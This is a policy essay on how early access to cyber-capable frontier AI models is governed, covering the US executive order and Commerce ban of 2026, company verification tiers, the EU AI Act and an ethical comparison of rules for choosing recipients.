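A more general argument is that any sensible rule for choosing recipients is too political for a private company to apply. A developer that wants early access to strengthen democracies has to decide which states are democratic, how to treat an ally that is becoming less so, and whom to deal with in a country where two groups claim to be the government. It also has to decide how to respond when powerful authoritarian states demand what smaller democracies have received. A simpler rule, such as giving the model to credible defenders first,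 has the same problem, because people may disagree about who counts as one. A US company may think of the firms whose products American consumers use, while a citizen of a smaller country may think first of the national cybersecurity agency.

This argument is convincing for governments and for infrastructure that matters more to one country than another, but less so for shared software. A developer can decide to start with the Linux kernel or a widely used browser by estimating how many people a flaw would harm, without judging any government. If this distinction holds, companies should give up decisions about states first and could keep decisions about open-source maintainers for longer.

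The developers accept part of the criticism. Gold's CNN report, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that the company did not believe it should be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". OpenAI was then opening its programme for cyber defenders to vetted bodies at every level of US government, which Baker contrasted with reserving the tools for the biggest companies. This widened access, but OpenAI still decided whom to admit. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest functions at first.

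Anthropic has proposed that a government agency, advised by industry, academics and civil society, should review at least once a year which developers are covered by safety rules. This would limit developers but still let them choose who gets early access.

### The executive order of 2 June

The US government's authority rests instead on the election of the president and on the task of protecting the country from attack, which is among the least disputed tasks of any government. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An executive order instructs federal agencies, but it cannot by itself give them powers over private companies that Congress has not granted. Section 3 deals with new AI models and gave the agencies 60 days to carry it out.

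They first had to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government communications, decides whether a model crosses that threshold. The director consults other officials, including the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no guarantee of seeing them.

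The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer can then choose those partners together to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

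The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or other permission for releasing AI models. A later clause states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that wanted to be a trusted partner and was turned down could not sue on the basis of the order.

The month-long preview gives the government access before other insiders. Other defenders lose nothing if the developer would have spent that month testing the model anyway. But the preview could also delay their access while attackers continue to progress. In the worked example from the previous section, that delay would leave insiders four months for repairs instead of five before attackers caught up, and 26% of their flaws would still be open instead of 19%.

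People disagree about how voluntary the system is. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The label alone imposes no duties, but it may matter to a company that sells to the government or fears its displeasure. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

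Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck defends the voluntary design on legal grounds. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, he describes voluntary review as the most a president can set up without Congress, since existing national security laws offer no obvious basis for making companies submit their models. His argument was only about review, and ten days after the order, the government found that it could use a different law to make a company withdraw a model from its users.

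The NSA has the strongest technical case for the role it was given. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, and adds that much of the world's most advanced code-breaking takes place at its headquarters. But the NSA also has a conflict of interest, because an intelligence agency can gain from leaving open a flaw that endangers the public.

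### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its filtered public version, Fable 5, which had been released three days earlier. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order was based on export control law, which governs which goods and technologies may go to foreigners. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

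The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's filters. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, and that officials had described only a narrow method of bypassing the filters. It said a demonstration of the method had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

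Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and it conceded that someone would probably find a general way round the filters eventually. The government's concern was therefore reasonable in principle, but its measure addressed that concern poorly. If the filters were weak, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one, while a vetted security engineer in London lost access to a model that was meant to have fewer filters. The mismatch probably arose because the law the government used regulates access by foreigners and has little to do with the quality of filters.

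Two days later, 54 security professionals published an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, reports that they asked the government to lift the ban and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" in future. They accepted that the models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but argued that rival models had equivalent abilities and that the ban mostly hurt defenders. The signatories included Facebook's former security chief and the head of the security company Sophos. Some work for firms that benefit from such tools, though that doesn't affect their point about procedure.

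The government eased the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a selected group in the United States. AFP's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes the group as a small number of cybersecurity firms, whereas Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) describes it as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. For those few days the government decided which organisations could use the model, and foreign ones had to wait. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

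In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new models before release, assign research teams to work on the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating ways to bypass misuse filters. According to Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

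The procedure was poor whichever side was right about the danger. The government gave Anthropic no detailed reasons and no hearing before the ban took effect, and the dispute ended in a negotiated settlement rather than an independent ruling. This mattered more because, earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. That history does not prove that the June ban was a punishment, but without detailed reasons outsiders could not rule it out.

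The ban also raises a problem under Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy, which requires that an institution not depart grossly from its stated procedures. On 2 June the government had ruled out using its new framework to create mandatory licences, but from 12 to 30 June Anthropic needed a licence to offer two of its models to foreigners. The ban did not strictly contradict the government's earlier position, since it rested on a separate law, but that distinction would have been little help to a developer that had planned its release around the order.

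### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody may read

On 26 June, the day the government partly lifted the ban on Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, OpenAI at first offered the model to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company. In practice, OpenAI proposed names and officials commented on them. OpenAI did not publish the list.

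OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved a wide release, and OpenAI set the launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

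Both descriptions may be accurate but incomplete. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government use force of law against Anthropic, whose chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico's reporting cited by Bove. After that, a government request is hard for a competitor to turn down. It is also hard to challenge, because a company that doesn't need legal permission has no refusal of permission to appeal.

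Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the system lacked consistent rules, firm limits on state power and transparency. The critics' main worry, according to Roytburg and Nolan, is that officials could favour some companies over others and the losers would have no legal remedy.

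The framework required by the June order could have answered these questions. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it did not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. According to Fortune (2026), the public does not know what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are, and smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy because they could not tell whether rules that the largest firms had helped to negotiate would suit them.

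Even participants were unsure how it worked. In September, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it was still unclear how to approach the government, who would review a model and which models were covered. One summarised the government's definition of a new frontier model as telling companies they would know when they were making one. Such a vague definition leaves almost every decision to the official who applies it.

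### The cryptography request

The government's influence also extended to research on models that nobody outside the companies had used. In December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. VandeHei reports that Google was involved to a lesser extent. The companies had told the government that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

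OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December, confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop attacks.

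They announced no pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) presented this as apparent confirmation that their tests were continuing. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions.

Here both gatekeepers behaved better than they had in June. The companies reported a danger they could have kept to themselves, and the government publicly advised moving to safer encryption. VandeHei considers this smart, proactive governance. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the White House's July statement that companies alone decide on releases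 was misleading about how the system worked or would soon work.

### A public body

The clearest example of a different approach is the European Union's AI Act, which gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers over general-purpose models such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The office can demand information and documents from a developer (Article 91). It can also evaluate a model, require access to it for that purpose and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation (Article 92).

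The security think tank RUSI compares the EU's powers with the US order in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. It accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine models, and says that doing so is neither new nor necessarily illegitimate. It objects that the US government examines them before anyone else, using a classified threshold and criteria that no outsider can see. The EU's powers are set out in a published law. The law firm Cooley draws the same contrast in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), noting that the EU also publishes its criteria for sorting AI by risk.

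The European approach is clearly better on procedural fairness. A company that receives a demand under Article 92 can check whether the demand meets the article's conditions and go to court if it thinks it doesn't. If the NSA designates a company's model under the US order, the company cannot check the designation against the benchmark, and the order gives it no right to sue.

Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act let the regulator examine a model, but they do not let it order Anthropic to give a Portuguese hospital or a Polish power company early access. A public body that chose early recipients would need further powers, and neither the EU nor the United States has created such a body so far.

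A public body would start with less knowledge than developers or governments. It would depend on developers for access to their models, and RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term. A new agency would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more, and staff who hope to work for those companies later may hesitate to offend them.

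RUSI also sees the opposite risk, that governments will capture companies. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with Washington alone, and a developer that the government has just labelled a risk is in no position to refuse. Developers also have an incentive to comply, because being a favoured partner can help them win government contracts. A published standard would not remove this pressure, but a company could cite it when officials asked for more than it required.

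Several members of the US Congress want the law to govern decisions about releasing AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

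The bills would therefore move the formal decision from developers and the NSA to a civilian regulator with powers granted by Congress. That would answer the objection that officials are improvising, but the regulator would not be independent, because the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, answers to the president. The bills mainly concern whether a model may be released at all, so developers could still choose their early partners unless the regulator made approval depend on that choice. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, longer than the head start Anthropic forecast for Mythos.

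A national regulator would also leave part of Bengio's objection unanswered. American voters can hold a US agency to account, at least indirectly, but people in other countries cannot, even though its decisions affect the software they use. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a gatekeeper would have a better claim to legitimacy if democratic states continued to consent to it. An international body could have that consent, but its members would have to agree on which states are trustworthy. Developers are poorly placed to settle that question, and governments might take years to do so.

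### Emergencies and secrets

Defenders of the present arrangements can reply that openness carries risks. A developer that published its benchmark in full would help others to train a model that scored just below the threshold. Publishing the details of a filter bypass would show people how to use it, and attackers could use a list of organisations with early access to choose where to try to steal the model. Decisions may also need to be quick, since there is no time for a hearing during an attack.

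These are good reasons for keeping particular facts secret and for acting before a hearing, but not for keeping the rules secret. A government can publish who makes the decision, which abilities lead to a review, how long a restriction lasts and how to challenge it, without telling attackers anything useful. It could also report each year how many models it had delayed or rejected. VandeHei, who approves of the NSA's involvement, could not find out why the administration keeps so much of it hidden.

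In June, secrecy even worked against its purpose. Only Anthropic could repair its filters, and it already knew how they worked, yet the letter did not describe the problem.

An appeal is possible even in an emergency. An order could take effect at once and lapse after a week unless a judge with security clearance confirmed it, in a closed hearing if necessary. The ban on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, so a judge would have had time to review it while it was still in force. A developer could offer a similar appeal to users it cuts off, by having an outside reviewer look at the case within a day or two.

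## How recipients are chosen

Whoever chooses the recipients needs a rule for ranking applicants. Glasswing had about 200 members in June, a tiny fraction of the defenders who could have used the model. Any rule will turn away many applicants with a good case, so those who apply it have to justify refusals as well as admissions.

### Criticality and maturity

One way to choose recipients under differential access starts with the model's cyber ability. Testers rate it on a scale such as AISI's, which runs from 0 (no skill) through apprentice, practitioner and expert to 6 (a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that detects intrusions like an apprentice but writes exploits like a moderately resourced state is rated 5.

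A higher score leads to tighter restrictions, which have three levels. Under "promote access", the loosest, the developer distributes the model as widely as it can and may offer defenders discounts or training. Under "manage access", it admits users in tiers, with more vetting for more powerful functions. "Deny by default" limits the model to a handful of closely monitored defenders, or in the extreme case to the developer and governments. Even then, the developer is supposed to look for defenders who could use the model safely.

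The gatekeeper then rates each defender on two scales. Criticality is how much damage a successful attack on the defender would cause. Maturity is how well the defender can use the model and keep it out of the wrong hands. Organisations that score high on both, such as the makers of the main operating systems and the largest cloud companies, are "keystone defenders". Many power and water companies are critical but immature. Independent researchers and universities are often mature but not critical, and they matter because they find flaws in other people's software. Keystone defenders and critical but immature organisations get priority, followed by mature but non-critical ones, while a small shop with no security staff waits.

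The ranking gives high priority to critical organisations with weak security, but many of them would fail the minimum security standard it sets for anyone who receives an advanced model. The framework would instead strengthen them indirectly, through the firms that make, install and monitor their equipment. The hardest question about selection is whether this indirect help is enough.

### What Anthropic asks of applicants

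Glasswing began close to "deny by default" and selected mainly for criticality. By one estimate, an attack on most of the June partners could affect more than 100 million people. This described the group, and Anthropic has not presented it as a cut-off. Anthropic explained at the time that many of those partners were vendors, companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations rely on. The estimate measures how many people are exposed but not how much the model would reduce their risk, which may be little if the company already employs hundreds of security engineers.

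Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that the first group included no civil society organisation, labour union or AI accountability group. They can only know this about the named partners, since Anthropic did not name the 40 or so others. Their objection is a weak argument for giving a union the model, because a union does not maintain operating systems. It is a better argument for consulting such groups on the criteria for choosing recipients, because deciding whether a hospital matters more than a payment system takes no expertise in exploits.

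Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a managed system with more explicit rules. In October, Anthropic expanded it from a single level of access to three tiers. The lowest tier, Defense Access, is for work such as analysing malware and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and writing exploits, and admits up to 75 people per organisation. Specialized Access admits up to 25 people per organisation and is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic considers Defense Access enough for most infrastructure operators.

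The evidence required rises steeply. A company's own testers must prove their skill and show that the company has an established security programme, with evidence such as a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can produce a redacted report or a client's reference. This concession is sensible because otherwise only established firms would qualify.

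For a few weeks, the rules also listed reasons why an organisation might not qualify. In the October version, Anthropic said it considered the legal environment an applicant works in, the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The current version omits this list, so applicants now know less about the grounds for refusal, although nothing suggests that the grounds have changed.

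### What OpenAI asks of applicants

OpenAI began from a different principle. In April, a week after Glasswing launched, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, applied automatically where possible. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. By September it had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces, ten times as many members as Glasswing had in June.

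The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the misuse filters for ordinary defensive work, and adults can apply for it as individuals. Daybreak Red is only for organisations and adds models specialised for cybersecurity. The tier also determines how recent a model users can get with looser filters. Blue alone loosens them only on some older models, and GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its public filters.

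As the models became more dangerous, OpenAI relied more on judgement. It says its reviewers now weigh identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Identity checks can be automatic, but the last factor requires judgement and is close to what Anthropic looked for in its Glasswing partners. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers first, with the others to follow over several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had objected to deciding centrally who gets access, but it did so for those few weeks.

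| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity, description of the work, secure login | Any paid plan |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | As above, plus background checks, controlled devices and proof of testing experience | Business plan or pay per use |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | As above, plus a review with the US government | Business plan or pay per use |
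| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Identity, intended use, and a hardware security key for individuals | Paid plan for individuals, half price for verified government bodies |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations and governments | Capability, intended use and risk | Standard commercial price for government bodies |

Neither company offers a full appeal. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after a week. It mentions reviewing appeals in connection with its identity check, but that check is only one part of an application. OpenAI at first allowed neither retries nor appeals after a failed identity check, according to a reply in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a thread on its user forum. Some applicants may now retry, but OpenAI still does not let its support staff overturn a refusal or explain the checks behind it.

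In another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing Anthropic's checks immediately but failing OpenAI's, even though the outside firm that checked the identity documents had approved them. Support could do nothing. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not share. But the company has since admitted to a technical fault in its verification process. Because of the fault, it removed some individuals' access and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of success. A review by a person with the power to correct mistakes would have been useful.

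Anthropic has not explained the method behind the estimate of 100 million people, or how the US government's view counts in decisions on Specialized Access. OpenAI has not explained how it weighs its four factors. Neither company's published rules include the number of applicants refused, their countries and industries, or the grounds for refusal. These totals would show how the rules work in practice, and publishing them would give attackers very little help.

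### Two places and four candidates

Even a fully open gatekeeper would have to decide what it is trying to achieve. Suppose it has two places left and four suitable candidates. The invented figures below show how many people a cyberattack on each candidate's systems could seriously harm, and by how many percentage points early access would cut each person's risk of that harm over the next year. Multiplying the two gives the number of people early access would be expected to spare from harm.

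| Candidate | People exposed | Cut in each person's risk | People spared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud provider | 500 million | 0.1 points | 500,000 |
| Open-source maintainer | 300 million | 0.3 points | 900,000 |
| Hospital network | 20 million | 1 point | 200,000 |
| Small country's power utility | 5 million | 4 points | 200,000 |

A gatekeeper that chooses by headcount picks the cloud provider and the maintainer. One that chooses by total benefit picks the same two but ranks the maintainer first, so the two rules would choose differently if there were only one place. A gatekeeper that seeks the largest reduction in any individual's risk picks the utility and the hospital network, a choice that spares 400,000 people instead of 1.4 million.

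The argument for maximizing total benefit is that each person spared counts equally, whichever list they are on. If another way of choosing recipients would leave a million more people to suffer, it is hard to explain to them why they should suffer so that others can have a larger share of the protection.

The case against it assumes that an arrangement has to be justifiable to each person affected. A customer of the utility gives up a 4-point cut in risk so that cloud users can each get a cut of 0.1 points. No single cloud user has a complaint nearly as strong, and if complaints should be compared one by one, many small ones cannot add up to outweigh a large one. Taken strictly, though, this view would favour a village over a continent whenever the villagers' gain was slightly larger per head, which few people would accept.

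So far the example treats every harm as equally bad, but losing power in winter or missing an operation may be worse than having an online account exposed. If the harms at the hospital and the utility are more than 2.5 times as bad as the others, giving access to either one produces more total benefit than giving it to the cloud provider. If they are more than 4.5 times as bad, either one also produces more than the maintainer. A gatekeeper who cares only about total benefit can therefore still choose the hospital and the utility.

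Choosing by need is different again, because the people in greatest danger may not be those the model would help most. Suppose the hospital network's patients face a 12% risk and the utility's customers face a 6% risk. A gatekeeper who had one place and chose by need would pick the hospital network, even though access would help each utility customer four times as much as each patient. People in need have a claim to some kind of help, but that help may be new equipment or more staff rather than access to the model.

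Choosing the maintainer and the utility is also a reasonable compromise. Together they spare 1.1 million people, almost 80% of the maximum, and they include the group whose members each have the most to gain. A gatekeeper could fill most places by total benefit and reserve some for candidates whose users would each gain a great deal.

Headcount is easy to measure, which is a practical advantage unrelated to fairness. A cloud company can count its customers, but nobody knows how much a model would cut the risk at a hospital. A gatekeeper with poor data will therefore tend to use headcount, which favours large companies.

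### Lotteries, prices and nationality

A lottery would give each of the four candidates an equal chance of a place. On average it would spare 900,000 people, half a million fewer than choosing by total benefit would. That is a large loss to accept for impartiality when the gatekeeper knows that one candidate would do much more good than another. A lottery makes more sense for candidates that the gatekeeper can't rank, such as the hospital network and the utility, which tie on total benefit.

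A lottery could also replace some queues. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access take longer than the two-week target because of high demand. If reviewers take applications in order of arrival, they favour firms that heard of the scheme early and had staff to fill in the forms. Drawing lots among complete applications would remove that advantage, and applicants could not improve their chances in the draw by lobbying.

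Selling places to the highest bidders would almost certainly admit the cloud provider and exclude the maintainer, which may have no income. Bidders would offer what access is worth to them, but most of the harm from an attack on shared software falls on other people. Neither company sells places this way. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

Price still affects what an organisation can do once it has access. *Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the price of Mythos Preview after the free credits as $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, a scan that read 100 million tokens of code and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. A bank could easily afford this, but a volunteer who had to repeat the scan after every release would soon have to stop. Anthropic described an earlier version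 of its verification programme as free, and the current rules list no application fee. However, members need a paid plan, and those on the cheapest plan pay for Mythos separately.

Liability terms may deter smaller organisations from joining. An organisation in OpenAI's programme must cover OpenAI's losses if someone uses the organisation's login in breach of the rules and a third party claims damages. Under OpenAI's published terms, the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply, and the only exemption is for government bodies that the law prevents from agreeing. A large software company can insure against this, but a town's water company may decide that it can't take the risk.

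Subsidies address part of the problem. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, which the company hoped defenders would use within six months. Water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers have priority. This is close to selection by need, but the subsidies start in the United States and reach partner countries later.

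Nationality affects selection in other ways too. Later in September, OpenAI promised Daybreak Blue to every verified government entity, under a plan to expand the US government's access to AI. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access to Mythos 5.2 for American public bodies through a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, regardless of an applicant's merits.

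An organisation's location can be evidence of danger. If the government there could force the organisation to hand over its login, giving it the model may amount to giving that government the model. A gatekeeper can assess this risk directly, as Anthropic's October list suggested, by asking what the law lets the government demand and who controls the organisation. That test would admit some applicants from a region and exclude others.

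Putting compatriots first is harder to justify. It is natural for a US company, which knows American institutions best and answers to American law, and a government owes its own citizens more than it owes foreigners. But if the small country in the example were foreign to the gatekeeper, a domestic-first rule would put its utility last, even though the utility's customers have the most to gain per person and living abroad doesn't make them less exposed.

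### Does protecting shared software protect everyone?

Defenders of the first two choices can reply that the utility's customers benefit too, because the utility runs open-source programs and rents computers from the cloud provider. This is the strongest reason for starting with widely used software. In the example, if all of the utility's customers also depend on both of the other candidates, their risk falls by about 0.4 points (0.1 plus 0.3). Direct access for the utility would have cut it by 4 points, ten times as much.

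The real proportion depends on how attackers get in. If they exploit a flaw in a common operating system, one patch may be all the utility needs. But many attacks on infrastructure have relied on how the operator set up its systems. In 2021 attackers reached Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the US east coast, through a remote connection that did not require a second proof of identity. In 2020 attackers targeting Israeli water systems found control panels that were open to the internet with weak logins. In the 2017 Triton attack, attackers could reach an industrial plant's safety system from its office network. None of the three attacks depended on a major software flaw. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 involved one, but poor separation between networks mattered more.

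These are a few famous cases, and attackers with cyber-capable models may exploit software flaws more often than earlier attackers did. Still, no patch from Microsoft or the Linux developers would have closed the remote connection at Colonial Pipeline, because someone had to examine the company's own systems. The defence therefore justifies giving early access to those who maintain the most widely shared code, but it doesn't justify leaving the operators of power systems, water systems and hospitals without any help of their own.

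Anthropic (2026) reached a similar view in October when it launched its Cyber Mission, a long-term programme for infrastructure and open-source software. It acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced the risk enough.

### When the weakest can't qualify

Security requirements exist because a stolen login gives attackers the model, and the harm then falls on everybody. The requirements can seem backwards, since organisations with poor security are the ones that need help, but an applicant's great need doesn't make it fair to ask others to bear that risk.

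The effect on small organisations depends on how demanding the requirements are. For Defense Access, an organisation needs a login with a second proof of identity, and every seven days it must replace the digital keys its programs use to reach the model. From 15 December 2026, it must use a form of login that a fake website cannot capture and stop using long-lived keys. A small hospital could meet the first requirements with some help, and would be safer for it, but it may need a specialist to meet the December ones. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also control its employees' devices and network connections and check their backgrounds, which rules out most small organisations. Few of these have staff who write exploits, so they lose little by being excluded.

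Lack of capacity is a bigger obstacle than the entry rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), infrastructure operators have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. Their control equipment may be decades old and cut off from outside networks, and in some industries any change to it requires a formal safety assessment. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". A utility with one overworked technician would probably not achieve the 4-point cut in the example, even if a gatekeeper gave it the model.

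The alternative is to give these organisations a service. Under Anthropic's rules for managed services, a security firm's own staff run the model on a customer's systems. The customer receives a report or repaired code that the staff have checked, and never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output. The firm needs separate approval for each service, which takes about a week. OpenAI's partners announced more than 35 products and services of their own in September. Anthropic's Cyber Mission also sends engineers to infrastructure operators and offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them.

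A service reduces the risk of leaks because fewer organisations hold a login. Using the invented odds from earlier, the chance of at least one intrusion in six months is 70% with 200 members, but would be 3% if five firms served the same 200 organisations. But an intruder at one of those firms might also find a list of every customer's weaknesses, so the firms would need much better security than an ordinary member.

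It also makes the choice between the four candidates less harsh. The gatekeeper could give one place to the open-source maintainer and the other to a security firm that serves both the hospital network and the utility. If the firm's service worked as well as direct access, this would spare 1.3 million people, nearly as many as the best possible pair, and the utility's customers would get their full 4 points. If it worked half as well, it would still spare 1.1 million.

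This remedy shifts the selection problem from Anthropic to the security firm, which now chooses its customers and, without a subsidy, will prefer those that pay. A utility that a firm turns down can't appeal to Anthropic, which may never learn of the refusal. Customers also come to depend on a supplier that knows where they are vulnerable and gains from selling them more work.

A nonprofit intermediary avoids some of this. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. The pilot provides access, training, and help with confirming flaws and getting them repaired, starting with public bodies and water systems. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the first group, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders working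 without enterprise*.

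## Countries and organisations left outside

Countries and organisations that wait for access are less able to defend their systems. They also get no early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, cannot test a developer's claims about its model, and may come to depend on a supplier whose government can cut them off. Patches from those with early access help outsiders defend their systems but do little about the other problems.

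### What outsiders lose

Weaker defence mainly hurts organisations that run their own software. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) describes the kind of review they are missing. One analyst at Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems with 138 code repositories in 12 days. The firm said a review of that size used to take a larger team several months. Anthropic says checking services one by one misses flaws that appear only when systems are connected. Patches from organisations with early access can't fix such flaws in a foreign hospital or ministry.

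The size of the loss also depends on the next-best tool. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and the weaker Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its misuse filters off. That gap is modest, but ordinary customers get Opus with the filters on. A security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

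Patches for shared software reach outsiders, but often late. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take* (2026) reports on a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 45% of companies that run computer systems for other organisations took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. In the worked example, a three-month delay in shared patches would leave outsiders with 71% of their flaws open at month 6 instead of 51%. Restricted access does not cause this delay, but the delay weakens the assurance that insiders' repairs protect everyone.

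The lack of early warning affects governments and everyone who relies on their advice. The UK's AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, expecting that no model released in 2026 would be able to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, running without its public misuse filters, succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as obsolete.

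Patches cannot replace this advice, which also covers systems that nobody patches any more. The advice is public, so a water company in Nairobi can follow it too. Countries without their own testers can therefore benefit from another country's, if those testers have access and publish what they find. For this reason, excluding a testing body may do more damage than excluding a single company.

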